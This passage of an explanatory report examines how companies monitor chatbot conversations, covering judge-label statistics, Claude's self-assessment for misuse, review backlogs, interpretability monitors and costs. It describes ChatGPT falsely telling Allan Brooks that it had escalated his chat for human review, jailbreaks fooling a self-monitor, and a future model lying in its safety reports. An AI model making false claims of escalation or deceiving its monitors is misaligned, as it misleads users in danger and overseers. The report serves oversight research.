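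A company can avoid shared blind spots by making one of the two "catches" a random sample, since a random sample is no more likely to include a failure that is easy to see than one that is hard to see. The 600 random Ash conversations served this purpose. But the readers still have to recognise the failures in the sample, and the sample will contain only a few.

### Combining many judge labels with a few human ones

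A random sample of human labels gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but the estimate is imprecise if the sample is small. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a judge's labels on the rest of the traffic to make it more precise. One way to write it is

estimate = failure rate in the human sample + w × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the human sample),

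where w is a weight. Suppose clinicians read 5,000 random conversations from the example and find 12 failures, a rate of 0.24%. The evaluator flagged 70 of those 5,000, or 1.4%, compared with 1.178% of all traffic. The sample happens to contain more flags than usual, so it probably contains more failures than usual too, and the method lowers the estimate.

The original version sets w to 1, which gives 0.24 + 1.178 − 1.4 = 0.018%, or 18 failures per 100,000, when the true number is 200. The estimate is too low because most of the extra flags were false alarms and the method counted each one as a failure. A later version, PPI++, chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. Here that weight is about 0.15, because only about 15% of flags mark real failures, and the estimate becomes 207.

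*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods mathematically and in simulations. With large samples, the original version is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and the tuned version is as precise as any method can be when both labels are yes or no. If clinicians read 5,000 random conversations in the example, the paper's formulas give the following approximate margins of error.

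| Method | Margin of error, failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±124 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±312 |
| Prediction-powered inference, original | ±278 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±115 |

Two of the three methods that use the evaluator do worse than human labels alone, and the third, the tuned version, does only slightly better. How much the tuned version helps depends on how closely the evaluator's labels follow the human ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb: the evaluator reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in the human labels that the evaluator's labels explain. For an evaluator with 90% recall and 99% specificity, this saving varies greatly with the base rate.

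| Failures per 100,000 | Human labels saved |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 83% |
| 2,000 | 57% |
| 200 | 14% |
| 20 | 2% |

By the same calculation, the Mayo Clinic judge described earlier, which assessed a chatbot that failed on 28% of questions, would save about 70% of the human labels. GPT-5.1, the judge in the colonoscopy study described earlier, would save about 15%.

### The limit on what a judge can save

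Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed if it is right no more often than the model it evaluates. For a chatbot, this condition holds when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the chatbot's replies are acceptable.

This limit probably applies to most evaluators of mature products. The evaluator in the example is right about 99% of the time, but 99.8% of the conversations are acceptable. To avoid the limit, the evaluator would have to make fewer mistakes than the chatbot does.

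The proof has two steps. First, Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can increase the effective number of human labels by more than a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Then they show that ρ² cannot exceed one-half when the judge is no more accurate than the model, so the factor cannot exceed two. Adding more judge labels does not help, because the uncertainty that remains comes from the small number of human labels.

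A high rate of agreement does not guarantee any saving. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can agree with people almost all the time and still have zero correlation with their labels. They also measured the possible savings on general-knowledge questions and on comparisons of chatbots' answers. The savings factor stayed below two, except when the strongest judges evaluated a much weaker model. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped somewhat, but the factor remained below two for models about as good as the judge.

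Those experiments used models from 2024, and today's judges are much better. The theorem still applies because it compares the judge with the chatbot, and chatbots have improved too. A company could exceed the limit if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a judge given a hospital's written instructions might make fewer mistakes than a chatbot answering from memory.

The limit applies only to unbiased methods, and some researchers accept a little bias for a steadier estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to calculate plausible ranges for the judge's recall and false-flag rate. It then finds the failure rate that best fits all the human and judge labels while keeping both rates within their ranges. This prevents a few odd labels from producing an absurd estimate.

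Shen and colleagues measured accuracy by the average squared error of the estimates. Their basic method reduced this error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that lets the judge's error rates vary with its confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. These improvements are useful, but a company would still need roughly as many human labels as before.

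Prediction-powered inference also has conditions that a team could easily break. People must label a random sample of the same traffic that the judge labels. Lee and colleagues showed in simulations that the estimate will be wrong if failures have become more common since people labelled the sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the team must not have used the same human labels to develop the judge. If a team adjusts the judge's prompt until the judge does well on 500 labelled conversations, the judge will look more accurate than it is on the rest of the traffic, and the confidence interval will be too narrow.

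### Reading more where failures are likely

Dorner's limit applies when people label conversations drawn uniformly at random. A company can do much better by sampling flagged and unflagged conversations at different rates and correcting for the difference.

Suppose clinicians can again read 5,000 of the 100,000 conversations in the example. They read all 1,178 flagged conversations and find 180 failures, then use the other 3,822 readings on a random sample of unflagged conversations. Only the number of failures that the evaluator missed is still uncertain, so the margin of error falls to about ±44 failures, compared with ±124 for a purely random sample of 5,000. A random sample would have to be more than five times as large to match that.

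Each unflagged conversation that the clinicians read represents about 26 unflagged conversations, including itself, because 98,822 ÷ 3,822 is about 26. If they find one failure in this sample, they should add 26 to the 180 failures they already know about. They have about a 45% chance of finding none. In that case, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 78 missed failures, so the total would be between 180 and 258, and the evaluator's recall would be at least about 70%.

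The same correction applies to Grow Therapy's practice of reading a larger share of low-scoring conversations. If clinicians read one in ten low-scoring conversations and one in 100 of the others, each poor conversation they find should count as ten in the first group and 100 in the second. Every conversation needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a group that nobody reads.

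Newer methods use the labels collected so far to choose which item a person labels next. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) start with a model that predicts the label of every item. At each step they choose one item for a person to label, favouring those the model is least sure of, and can then update the model. To keep the estimate unbiased, they divide the model's error on each labelled item by the probability of choosing that item.

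On eight datasets, Wu and colleagues' method was nearly always more precise than an earlier one that goes through items in a fixed order and cannot return to those it skips, but it did not always beat simpler methods, including uniform random sampling. The researchers' first formula for the margin of error sometimes gave intervals that were too narrow when people had labelled few items, so they added a correction.

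Rare failures make this danger worse. If an evaluator is confidently wrong about a conversation, a method that favours uncertain cases will seldom select that conversation. When it does, the one failure counts for many others and raises the estimate sharply. In the example, if clinicians had read only 382 unflagged conversations, a single failure among them would have raised the estimate from 180 to 439. If they had found none, the sample would have given no sign that the evaluator had missed any failures.

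A developer that controls the model can instead deliberately make failures more common and then calculate the ordinary rate from the results. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests this approach on models that write computer code. When the researchers labeled the same number of ordinary outputs, they usually found no failures. But amplification did not always produce the failures that the ordinary model makes. When it produced few of them, some estimates were far below the true count, and others were far above it because a single rare failure dominated the calculation.

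## Monitoring general-purpose assistants with millions of users

Flo's clinicians read conversations about one subject and the Ash audit looked for one kind of danger, but people use a general-purpose assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT for almost anything. Its developer has to look for fraud, hacking, child abuse and users in crisis among mostly ordinary requests. Reviewers who read conversations at random find little of this. If one conversation in 100,000 belongs to a criminal operation, a team that reads 5,000 at random has about a 5% chance of seeing one. Automated evaluators therefore have to choose nearly all the conversations that reviewers read.

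### How Claude assesses its own conversations

Since June 2026 Anthropic has had Claude assess its own conversations for misuse, a method the company calls self-assessment. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude answers with a compact report that states whether the user may have asked for something harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation, whether Claude refused, and, in one sentence, what led to the assessment. The user never sees this exchange, and Claude does not carry it into the rest of the conversation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

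Self-assessment adds little computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each one it computes numbers that it uses to process later tokens. It stores these numbers in the KV cache so that it does not have to recompute them for every new token. When Claude finishes a reply, the cache covers nearly everything the assessment needs. A separate judge cannot use another model's cache, so it has to process the whole conversation along with its rubric. For a conversation of 5,000 tokens and a rubric of 3,000, that would be 8,000 tokens, compared with perhaps a few dozen for the self-assessment. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computing needed for live traffic, while some separate safety models take up nearly a quarter of a system's computing.

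Claude can work from a short instruction because it learned the rules in training. Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and write example assessments, then trained Claude to reproduce those assessments. Claude was trained only on the assessment in each example, so that it would not learn to imitate the harmful requests. In a second stage, Claude practised on simulated conversations and scored higher for using the right format, recognising harm, choosing the right category and subcategory, reporting refusals correctly, and setting a priority close to the stronger model's.

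### What the 78% measures

Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model, prompted as a classifier, labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%.

This test compares Claude with another language model, whereas the Mayo Clinic compared its judge with physicians. If Claude and the stronger classifier both overlook a harmful conversation, the test does not count it as a miss. Claude also learned to assess conversations from a stronger model, and 凤凰网 points out that it will inherit that model's blind spots. If the classifier in the test was the same model or a close relative, the 78% partly measures how closely Claude matches the model it learned from. To find out what both models miss, people would have to read some conversations that neither flagged.

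Even measured against a perfect standard, most flags would be false alarms when misuse is rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, self-assessment would raise 1,154 flags, and about one in seven would be correct. The priority score therefore matters a great deal, because it determines which flagged conversations a person sees first.

In a test of four model sizes reported by 凤凰网, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. The 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, probably because the two figures come from different models or different sets of conversations, so only the trend is safe to use. Larger models may score better partly because they are more similar to the yardstick; Kim and Goel both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. But similarity is unlikely to explain most of so large an increase.

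Anthropic also tested whether Claude could recognise kinds of misuse that were missing from its self-assessment training. When Anthropic removed every example of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall on the missing category hardly fell. For fraud, it stayed at 80% to 90% or more. This is encouraging given that Flo's Critic, which learned from breaches of 44 written rules, missed some errors that clinicians recognised. But it is a weaker test of novel dangers because Claude would have read a great deal about fraud and hacking in its general training.

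### Looking for accounts as well as conversations

Anthropic does not use self-assessment to block replies. When the researchers tried it as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. A blocked attacker learns which wording failed and can try another. Suppose each attempt independently has a 22% chance of escaping detection. The chance that at least one gets through is then 71% after five attempts and 92% after ten.

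If the attacker can't see the flags, repeated attempts instead make detection more likely. If the attempts were independent, the chance that all five escape would be about one in 2,000. In practice, an attacker who finds a wording that works will keep using it, so the difference between blocking and silent flagging is smaller. But that difference explains why an evaluator that is poor at blocking attacks can still be useful for monitoring.

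Every night the system groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to Anthropic's safety staff. The company had already experimented with looking across conversations. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a method for monitoring Claude's use of computers and presents it as early research with room for improvement. A model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can notice patterns that no single interaction reveals.

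Grouping also removes many false alarms. If an account had 100 harmless conversations in a day, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, it would have only about a 1 in 300 chance of collecting five or more flags. If ten of those conversations were harmful instead, and the evaluator had a 78% chance of catching each, the account would reach five flags more than 99% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the false flags are unrelated. A company that tests its clients' computer security might trigger them every day for the same reason, and grouping would push it to the top of the queue. Administrators can reduce the problem by adding a note to the self-assessment instruction, for example that an account has permission to look for weaknesses in one open-source program. Claude then accepts work on that program but still flags attacks on other targets.

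The method has found misuse that Anthropic's other tools missed. 凤凰网 reports that one business customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and that Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, staff used the method's flags to find a group using Claude Code to automate scams in which criminals win a victim's trust before taking their money. Other flags pointed to attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning to train rival models.

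These cases are good evidence that self-assessment catches things the other evaluators miss, which is the main reason to add an evaluator. They do not show how much misuse none of Anthropic's tools catch. They are also skewed towards the kind of misuse that grouping detects best, because an operation on that scale leaves many flags on one account. Grouping does not help when someone mentions suicide once, or asks one dangerous question and leaves, so the reviewer depends on the priority that Claude gave that single conversation.

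### A model that judges itself

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that Anthropic has made a risky exchange. An attacker may fool the model with a jailbreak, a prompt that persuades it to ignore its rules. Self-assessment then relies on the same model to recognise that it was fooled. A small separate classifier may understand the conversation less well, but the jailbreak has not already persuaded it to cooperate.

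An overall recall figure can hide how often Claude fails to flag harmful requests that it went along with. Claude should find it easy to flag conversations in which it refused a request, because it had already recognised the danger. Suppose that Claude refused 60% of the harmful requests in a test and flagged all of those. An overall recall of 78% would then mean that it flagged only 45% of the harmful requests it had gone along with, which matter most. A company that uses Claude to monitor its own conversations should measure recall on those requests separately.

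Having more context also helps, since Kumar and colleagues found that judges do badly without the evidence they need. When Claude assesses one of its own conversations, it has the system prompt, the earlier messages and the results of any tools it used. A company could give all of this to a separate judge, but would then pay to process it twice.

Self-assessment is less suited to catching Claude's own faults. It did record cases in which Claude, working as an agent, took actions the user had not authorised. But as 凤凰网 notes, a future model that had learned to deceive people in its replies could also lie in its reports. An honest mistake may be just as hard to catch. If Claude gives a wrong drug dose because it believes the dose is correct, it may still believe so when asked to reflect on the safety of the conversation.

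Zhang and colleagues describe self-assessment as an additional layer of defence and say it has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. O'Shei likewise expects companies to combine it with fixed controls that a model's own reasoning cannot override. The evidence is much stronger for using self-assessment alongside separate evaluators than for replacing them with it.

### Too few people to read the flags

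Flagging a message can protect someone only if a person or a program acts on the flag. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. Sarah, who did this work, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. Her account is good evidence of what the job was like, but weaker evidence of how many people in danger the company failed to help, because reviewers know little about the conversations that never reach them.

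A shortage of reviewers quickly delays reviews. Suppose evaluators send a team 1,000 conversations a day and the team can read 800. After a month, 6,000 are waiting, and if the team reads them in order of arrival, a new one will wait more than a week, which is far too long if the user is thinking about suicide that night. A priority score lets the team read the most urgent conversations first, but those with low scores may never be read, including any that the evaluator scored too low.

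*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked internal documents to show that OpenAI also pays people to read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve its models, and that some of these chats contain sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of readers in the hundreds. OpenAI could not just move these contractors to its safety queue, because someone hired to compare answers may not be able to assess a suicide risk. But their number suggests that the size of a safety team depends partly on what a company decides to pay people to read.

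OpenAI has published one figure on the last step of this process, referral to law enforcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company referred more than 200 cases in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. The figure comes without a breakdown. A low number could mean that serious threats are rare, that the evaluators miss them, or that reviewers seldom decide to call the police. To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know how many conversations the evaluators flagged, how many of those were read by a person, and how long each one waited for review.

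### Allan Brooks's conversations

In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced a user, Allan Brooks, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Brooks had no history of mental illness. Fortune (2025) reports that he believed this for around three weeks and stopped with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analysed more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages (*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, 2025).

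Adler's result shows that the classifiers could detect the problem, but the evidence does not establish that OpenAI received these warnings in May and ignored them. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, a news report on the analysis, notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI was running such classifiers on ChatGPT conversations at the time.

A company may miss a harm because its staff are not looking for it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Even with a high-recall evaluator, a company can miss every case if it does not run the evaluator on live traffic.

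The analysis also doesn't show how useful the flags would have been, because Adler applied the tools to a conversation he already knew had gone badly wrong. A classifier that detects excessive agreement might also flag many harmless chats, and one conversation cannot show how many. Looking across a user's whole history would probably have helped, for the same reason it helps Anthropic find scammers. Even over a full month, a million words is more than 30,000 a day, and a user with that much text and repeated flags would stand out from nearly everyone else.

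Brooks tried to alert OpenAI. When he told ChatGPT to report what had happened, it replied that it was escalating the conversation, and later that it had marked the chat for human review as a serious incident. Both claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review and has no access to any automatic flags on a conversation. A false promise like this is dangerous because a user who believes help is coming has less reason to contact a person.

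Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff and described serious psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. After he objected, he received general advice about chatbots making mistakes, and a third attempt did no better. Adler has some sympathy for the company, which receives a huge number of questions and whose support staff often lack the training to deal with a crisis. Still, Adler had the emails, and they document the case's clearest failure to act on a warning. The complaint reached OpenAI without depending on any classifier, but nobody recognised it as a report of serious harm.

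### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since made several changes, most of which let software respond without waiting for a reviewer. GPT-5 came with a router that sends sensitive messages to models better suited to handle them, which Adler regards as a version of what he recommended. OpenAI also encourages users to start new chats because, it acknowledges, its safeguards work less well in long conversations. Some changes came slowly. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes how safety researchers suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break, but the idea lapsed for months, partly because some colleagues considered the study behind it too small. The MIT Media Lab, which had worked on that study, later found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated mental-health crises.

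In October 2026 OpenAI announced that if a user's recent chats showed warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would be more cautious with information that could be misused. Bot Mutiny reports that the company was also developing automated ways to intervene earlier when someone fixates on hurting another person, including ending the chat. Responding automatically avoids the wait for human review, but nobody confirms the flag first, so a novelist or a frightened victim may lose help because of a false alarm. OpenAI can limit that harm by reserving the strongest responses for patterns that persist over several chats.

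When a user is in danger, software often has to alert someone else. OpenAI's trusted-contact feature, described earlier, has trained reviewers check automated flags before a friend or relative of an adult user is contacted. The company launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that most of the product's protections failed, and that it did not alert parents when users talked about self-harm or suicide. A missing alert can mean that the classifier overlooked the danger or that its flag was not passed on, and these problems need different fixes. Testing only the classifier would not reveal the second problem, so a company should also send test conversations through the whole system and check that a person receives the warning in time.

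### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

All the evaluators so far read text written by a user or a model. A developer can also examine the numbers that a model computes while it produces that text. The simplest tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise patterns in those numbers that tend to accompany, for example, a request for malicious code. Probes add little computation because the model has to compute the numbers anyway. But a conventional probe detects only the categories that its developers chose in advance. 凤凰网 contrasts this with Claude's ability to flag kinds of misuse that were missing from its self-assessment training.

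Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language, so they could in principle reveal a problem that nobody had listed. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that this approach is proving workable, although a complete account of how a model works remains out of reach. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

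Monitors of internal activity could help catch deception that self-assessment misses. A model can conceal something by writing a false report, but the same thing may be harder to hide from a monitor of its internal activity. How well this works is difficult to test, because developers have few natural examples of models hiding their intentions and must create most of their own.

Monitors that read a model's internal activity will probably help less with honest mistakes. If the model has no sign that its answer is wrong, its internal activity may contain nothing for a monitor to detect. In the test on financial questions described earlier, most of the confident errors went unread even when answers were ranked using internal activity.

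## What each kind of checking costs

Most of the cost of checking a chatbot's conversations is people's time. A company can save much of that time by using automated evaluators to select what people read. It then pays for computing, for people to read false alarms, and for new tests of the evaluators whenever something changes. Checking also burdens reviewers and users in ways that don't appear in the company's accounts.

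### A reading budget

In the earlier example, 200 of 100,000 conversations contain a failure, and each evaluator has 90% recall and 99% specificity. Suppose that reviewers need five minutes per conversation and recognise every failure they read. In the row for one evaluator, the last column of the table below gives the review hours per failure found. In the other rows, it gives the extra hours per extra failure found, compared with reading only that evaluator's flags.

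| What people read | Conversations | Hours | Failures found | Hours per extra failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator's flags | 1,178 | 98 | 180 | 0.55 |
| Flags from either of two evaluators, errors unrelated | 2,184 | 182 | 198 | 4.7 |
| Flags from either of two evaluators, misses correlated at 0.5 | 2,175 | 181 | 189 | 9.2 |
| Everything | 100,000 | 8,333 | 200 | 412 |

With one evaluator, reviewers find a failure for every 33 minutes of reading. An unrelated second evaluator catches 18 of the 20 failures that the first one missed, but it also adds 988 false alarms to the queue, so each of those 18 takes reviewers an average of 4.7 hours to find.

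The third row assumes that the two evaluators miss many of the same failures but raise false alarms on different conversations. If their false alarms also had a correlation of 0.5, the second evaluator would add 503 conversations to the queue instead of 997. It would still find only nine extra failures, but each would again take 4.7 hours of review. The worst evaluator to add is therefore one that misses the same failures as the first but raises false alarms on different conversations.

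A random audit of 600 unflagged conversations takes 50 hours and will probably find no missed failures, since reviewers would have to read for 412 hours on average to find one. The company runs the audit to put an upper limit on the rate of missed failures. That limit is loose for rare failures, but if a new fault affected one unflagged conversation in 100, the audit would miss it less than 1% of the time.

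Specificity has a large effect on these results. If both evaluators left 99.9% of acceptable conversations unflagged, reading the first one's flags would take 23 hours, and finding each extra failure with an unrelated second evaluator would take about 0.55 hours instead of 4.7. A company may therefore get more from reducing its first evaluator's false alarms than from buying another evaluator. The base rate matters just as much. At the original specificity, with only 20 failures in 100,000 conversations, finding each extra failure with the second evaluator would take 46 hours.

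The other assumptions are easier to adjust. Doubling the reading time doubles every figure in hours, and if reviewers catch only 70% of the failures they read, finding each one takes 43% longer.

### The price of a person and of a judge

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the judge described earlier, which scored summaries of patients' records in 22 seconds, cost about five cents a summary. The median of the judge's scores over seven runs agreed closely with the median of seven physicians' scores, so a company that wanted the same reliability would pay for seven runs, or about 35 cents a summary.

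Two other comparisons involve cheaper labour. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* compares a language model with research assistants who read hospital notes to determine whether patients had come from a care facility. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compares a judge with online workers who check a model's explanations of persuasive images. The researchers assumed that each of three workers took one minute and did not time them.

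| Task | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a summary of a patient's records | 10 minutes | 22 seconds, $0.05 |
| Classifying an admission note | 2.5 minutes, $0.63–0.83 | 4–6 seconds, $0.03 |
| Checking an explanation of an image | 3 minutes in total, $0.60 | 2 seconds, $0.017 |

The research assistants earned $15 to $20 an hour, and the calculation for the online workers used $12. Clinicians cost much more. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median registered nurse earned $45 an hour in 2024 and the median physician at least $115. *Metric Match* (2026) cites up to $500 an hour for labelling by an expert oncologist. Reading one evaluator's 1,178 flags would cost about $4,400 with nurses, $11,300 with physicians and $49,000 with oncologists at $500 an hour, before overheads.

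Judges vary even more in price. Rao and Callison-Burch paid about a cent for 1,000 verdicts from a decision model and between $0.37 and $4.11 for the same number from ordinary judges. At that price, a decision model could judge all 100,000 conversations for less than $2. But if it raised as many false alarms as the second evaluator in the example, physicians would still spend about $9,600 worth of time reading its additional flags. The low price is also less attractive because the ordinary judges made nearly all of the same confident errors as the decision model.

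The cost of an automated judge depends on how much text it reads and writes. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) calculates the cost of using GPT-4.1 to check each reply from a company's question-answering system. The judge reads about 3,000 tokens at $3 per million and writes about 400 at $12 per million, so each check costs about 1.4 cents, a third of it for output. Checking every reply in 100,000 ten-reply conversations would cost about $14,000.

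The cost of automated checking also grows with the number of criteria. In *AsymmetryZero* (2026), applying one criterion to one output cost 6.4 cents with a panel of five leading models and 0.19 cents with a panel of five compact models. At those prices, checking 100,000 conversations against each of Flo's 44 rules separately would cost about $280,000 with the leading models, 25 times as much as paying physicians to read the 1,178 flags. The compact models would cost about $8,400, but their panel did not reach the same decisions as the leading models' panel.

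Paying for judges to confer seems to be a poor use of money. Croxford and colleagues had several copies of a model discuss each summary under the direction of another copy. This cost substantially more than using a single judge, and the best version agreed slightly less with the physicians (an ICC of 0.77 compared with 0.82), although the difference could be due to chance. In one case, though, the single judge gave a summary 3 out of 5 for organisation, matching the physicians' median, while the copies agreed on a 5.

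### When a severe failure is worth the price

In the example, a second judge adds $5,000 in computing costs at five cents a conversation. Having physicians read its additional flags brings the added cost to about $14,600. That is about $810 for each extra failure found if the second judge's errors are unrelated to the first's, or about $1,600 if their misses are correlated as in the table's third row.

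The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at more than $13 million in 2023. By that standard, spending $1,600 to find a failure would be worthwhile if finding it had more than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of preventing a death. A failure such as giving a dangerous drug dose could plausibly meet that test, but forgetting to end with a follow-up question could not.

The value of a finding also depends on whether it leads to a repair that protects later users. The first example of an unknown fault may be worth far more than $1,600, but a fiftieth is worth very little if engineers are already fixing the fault.

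A company can spend less time on each extra failure it finds by using the second evaluator only where severe failures are likely, much as McGee and colleagues proposed giving priority to risky questions. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 conversations concern risky subjects and contain half of the failures. Using an unrelated second evaluator on only those conversations would find nine extra failures, at about half an hour each. Only the first evaluator would check the other 95,000, so the saving depends on the company being right about where the severe failures are.

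### Checks that run on every message

Live checks have to be cheap because they run on all traffic, and fast because the user is waiting. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company reduced the cost of classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries.

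The engineers found that a classifier could detect more jailbreaks if it read the request and the reply together, since an attacker might, for example, have Claude call a dangerous chemical a "food flavoring". This more than halved successful attacks but required 50% more computing. They then added a first check that needs less computing, a probe of Claude's internal activity that screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the classifier.

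This two-stage system adds about 1% to the computing cost. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. On a service with ten million harmless queries a day, the original version would wrongly refuse about 38,000 more of them, while the new one would refuse about 5,000.

In this design, the second stage never examines an exchange that the first stage passes, so it cannot catch what the first stage misses. If each stage caught 95% of harmful exchanges and their misses were unrelated, the system would catch about 90%. A company can reduce this loss by making the first stage flag exchanges more readily, because a false alarm there uses some extra computing but does not interrupt the user.

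凤凰网 reports a figure of under 2% for self-assessment, which would make it much cheaper than Anthropic's original classifiers but not clearly cheaper than the newer system. However, self-assessment covers many kinds of misuse, while the classifiers look for a narrow group of dangers.

Outsiders can check few of these costs. In an Alignment Science Blog post about cheap ways to monitor a model, Anthropic gives only illustrative costs because it keeps the design of the experiment's largest model secret for commercial reasons.

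### Interrupting users

A live false alarm mostly burdens the user, so a company that looks only at its own spending will underestimate the harm. The user may lose a legitimate answer or start ignoring warnings. By default, Claude Code asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approve 93% of these requests and over time stop looking closely at them.

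Approval requests can be useful even when users approve 93% of them, because the other 7% may include serious mistakes. But someone who sees 50 requests a day will approve about 46 of them, and may approve a dangerous one out of habit. Anthropic responded with a mode in which classifiers make many of these decisions, so users see fewer requests. This is safer only if the classifiers miss dangerous commands less often than users do.

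For stored conversations, false alarms use up reviewers' time instead. The Ash team raised its threshold because there were more flags than its psychologists could read. This saved the psychologists time but risked lowering recall.

### Testing the evaluators again

An evaluator's measured recall applies to a particular model, prompt and set of rules. When any of these changes, the company must decide how much of the measurement to repeat, and the cost depends heavily on what changed.

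Checking a new version of the evaluator costs the least, because the company can run it on conversations that people have already labelled. With about 140 known failures, the company could measure a recall of 90% to within five percentage points, and running the evaluator on them would cost about $7 at five cents a verdict. The test would also have to include acceptable conversations, because otherwise an evaluator that flagged everything would pass. With such a test, MagicSchool would have learned in advance that an upgrade made its evaluator reject nearly everything.

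A change to the rules costs more, because some of the old labels may now be wrong. If two reviewers each relabel the same 1,000 conversations at five minutes per conversation, they need a total of 167 hours. Detailed labels can take far longer. To test VeriFact, a system described by Genovese and colleagues that checks hospital summaries against patients' records, three clinicians spent a total of 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements. At $115 an hour, that is about $186,000, which is too much to spend after every edit to the rules.

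Changing the chatbot requires the most review work. Old conversations don't show how a new version fails, so reviewers have to find new failures, which are rare. At the example's base rate, they would have to read about 70,000 random conversations to find 140 failures, which would take nearly 6,000 hours. A realistic plan is to read all of the new version's flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest, and to accept a rougher estimate of recall.

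An automated judge can speed up the labelling. Genovese and colleagues describe a study of medical answers in which using a judge cut the clinicians' work from about six hours to 35 minutes. But these labels are risky for testing the judge, because clinicians who defer to its verdicts would make it look more accurate than it is.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of comparing a judge with experts once, on whatever examples are convenient, and relying on the judge afterwards. It cites research in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication, so a company that adds a rule should test the judge on that rule separately. The paper recommends that experts keep rating some outputs alongside the judge, and explains how to calculate the number of expert ratings needed based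 on how well the judge predicts them.

### Strain on reviewers

Triage makes reviewers' work more efficient but can also make it more distressing. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each conversation reads 72 in a six-hour day. In the example, that reviewer would encounter about one failure a week in randomly sampled conversations but 11 a day in flagged ones. If the evaluator is designed to detect users in danger, many of the false alarms will be upsetting too, because they often concern the same subjects.

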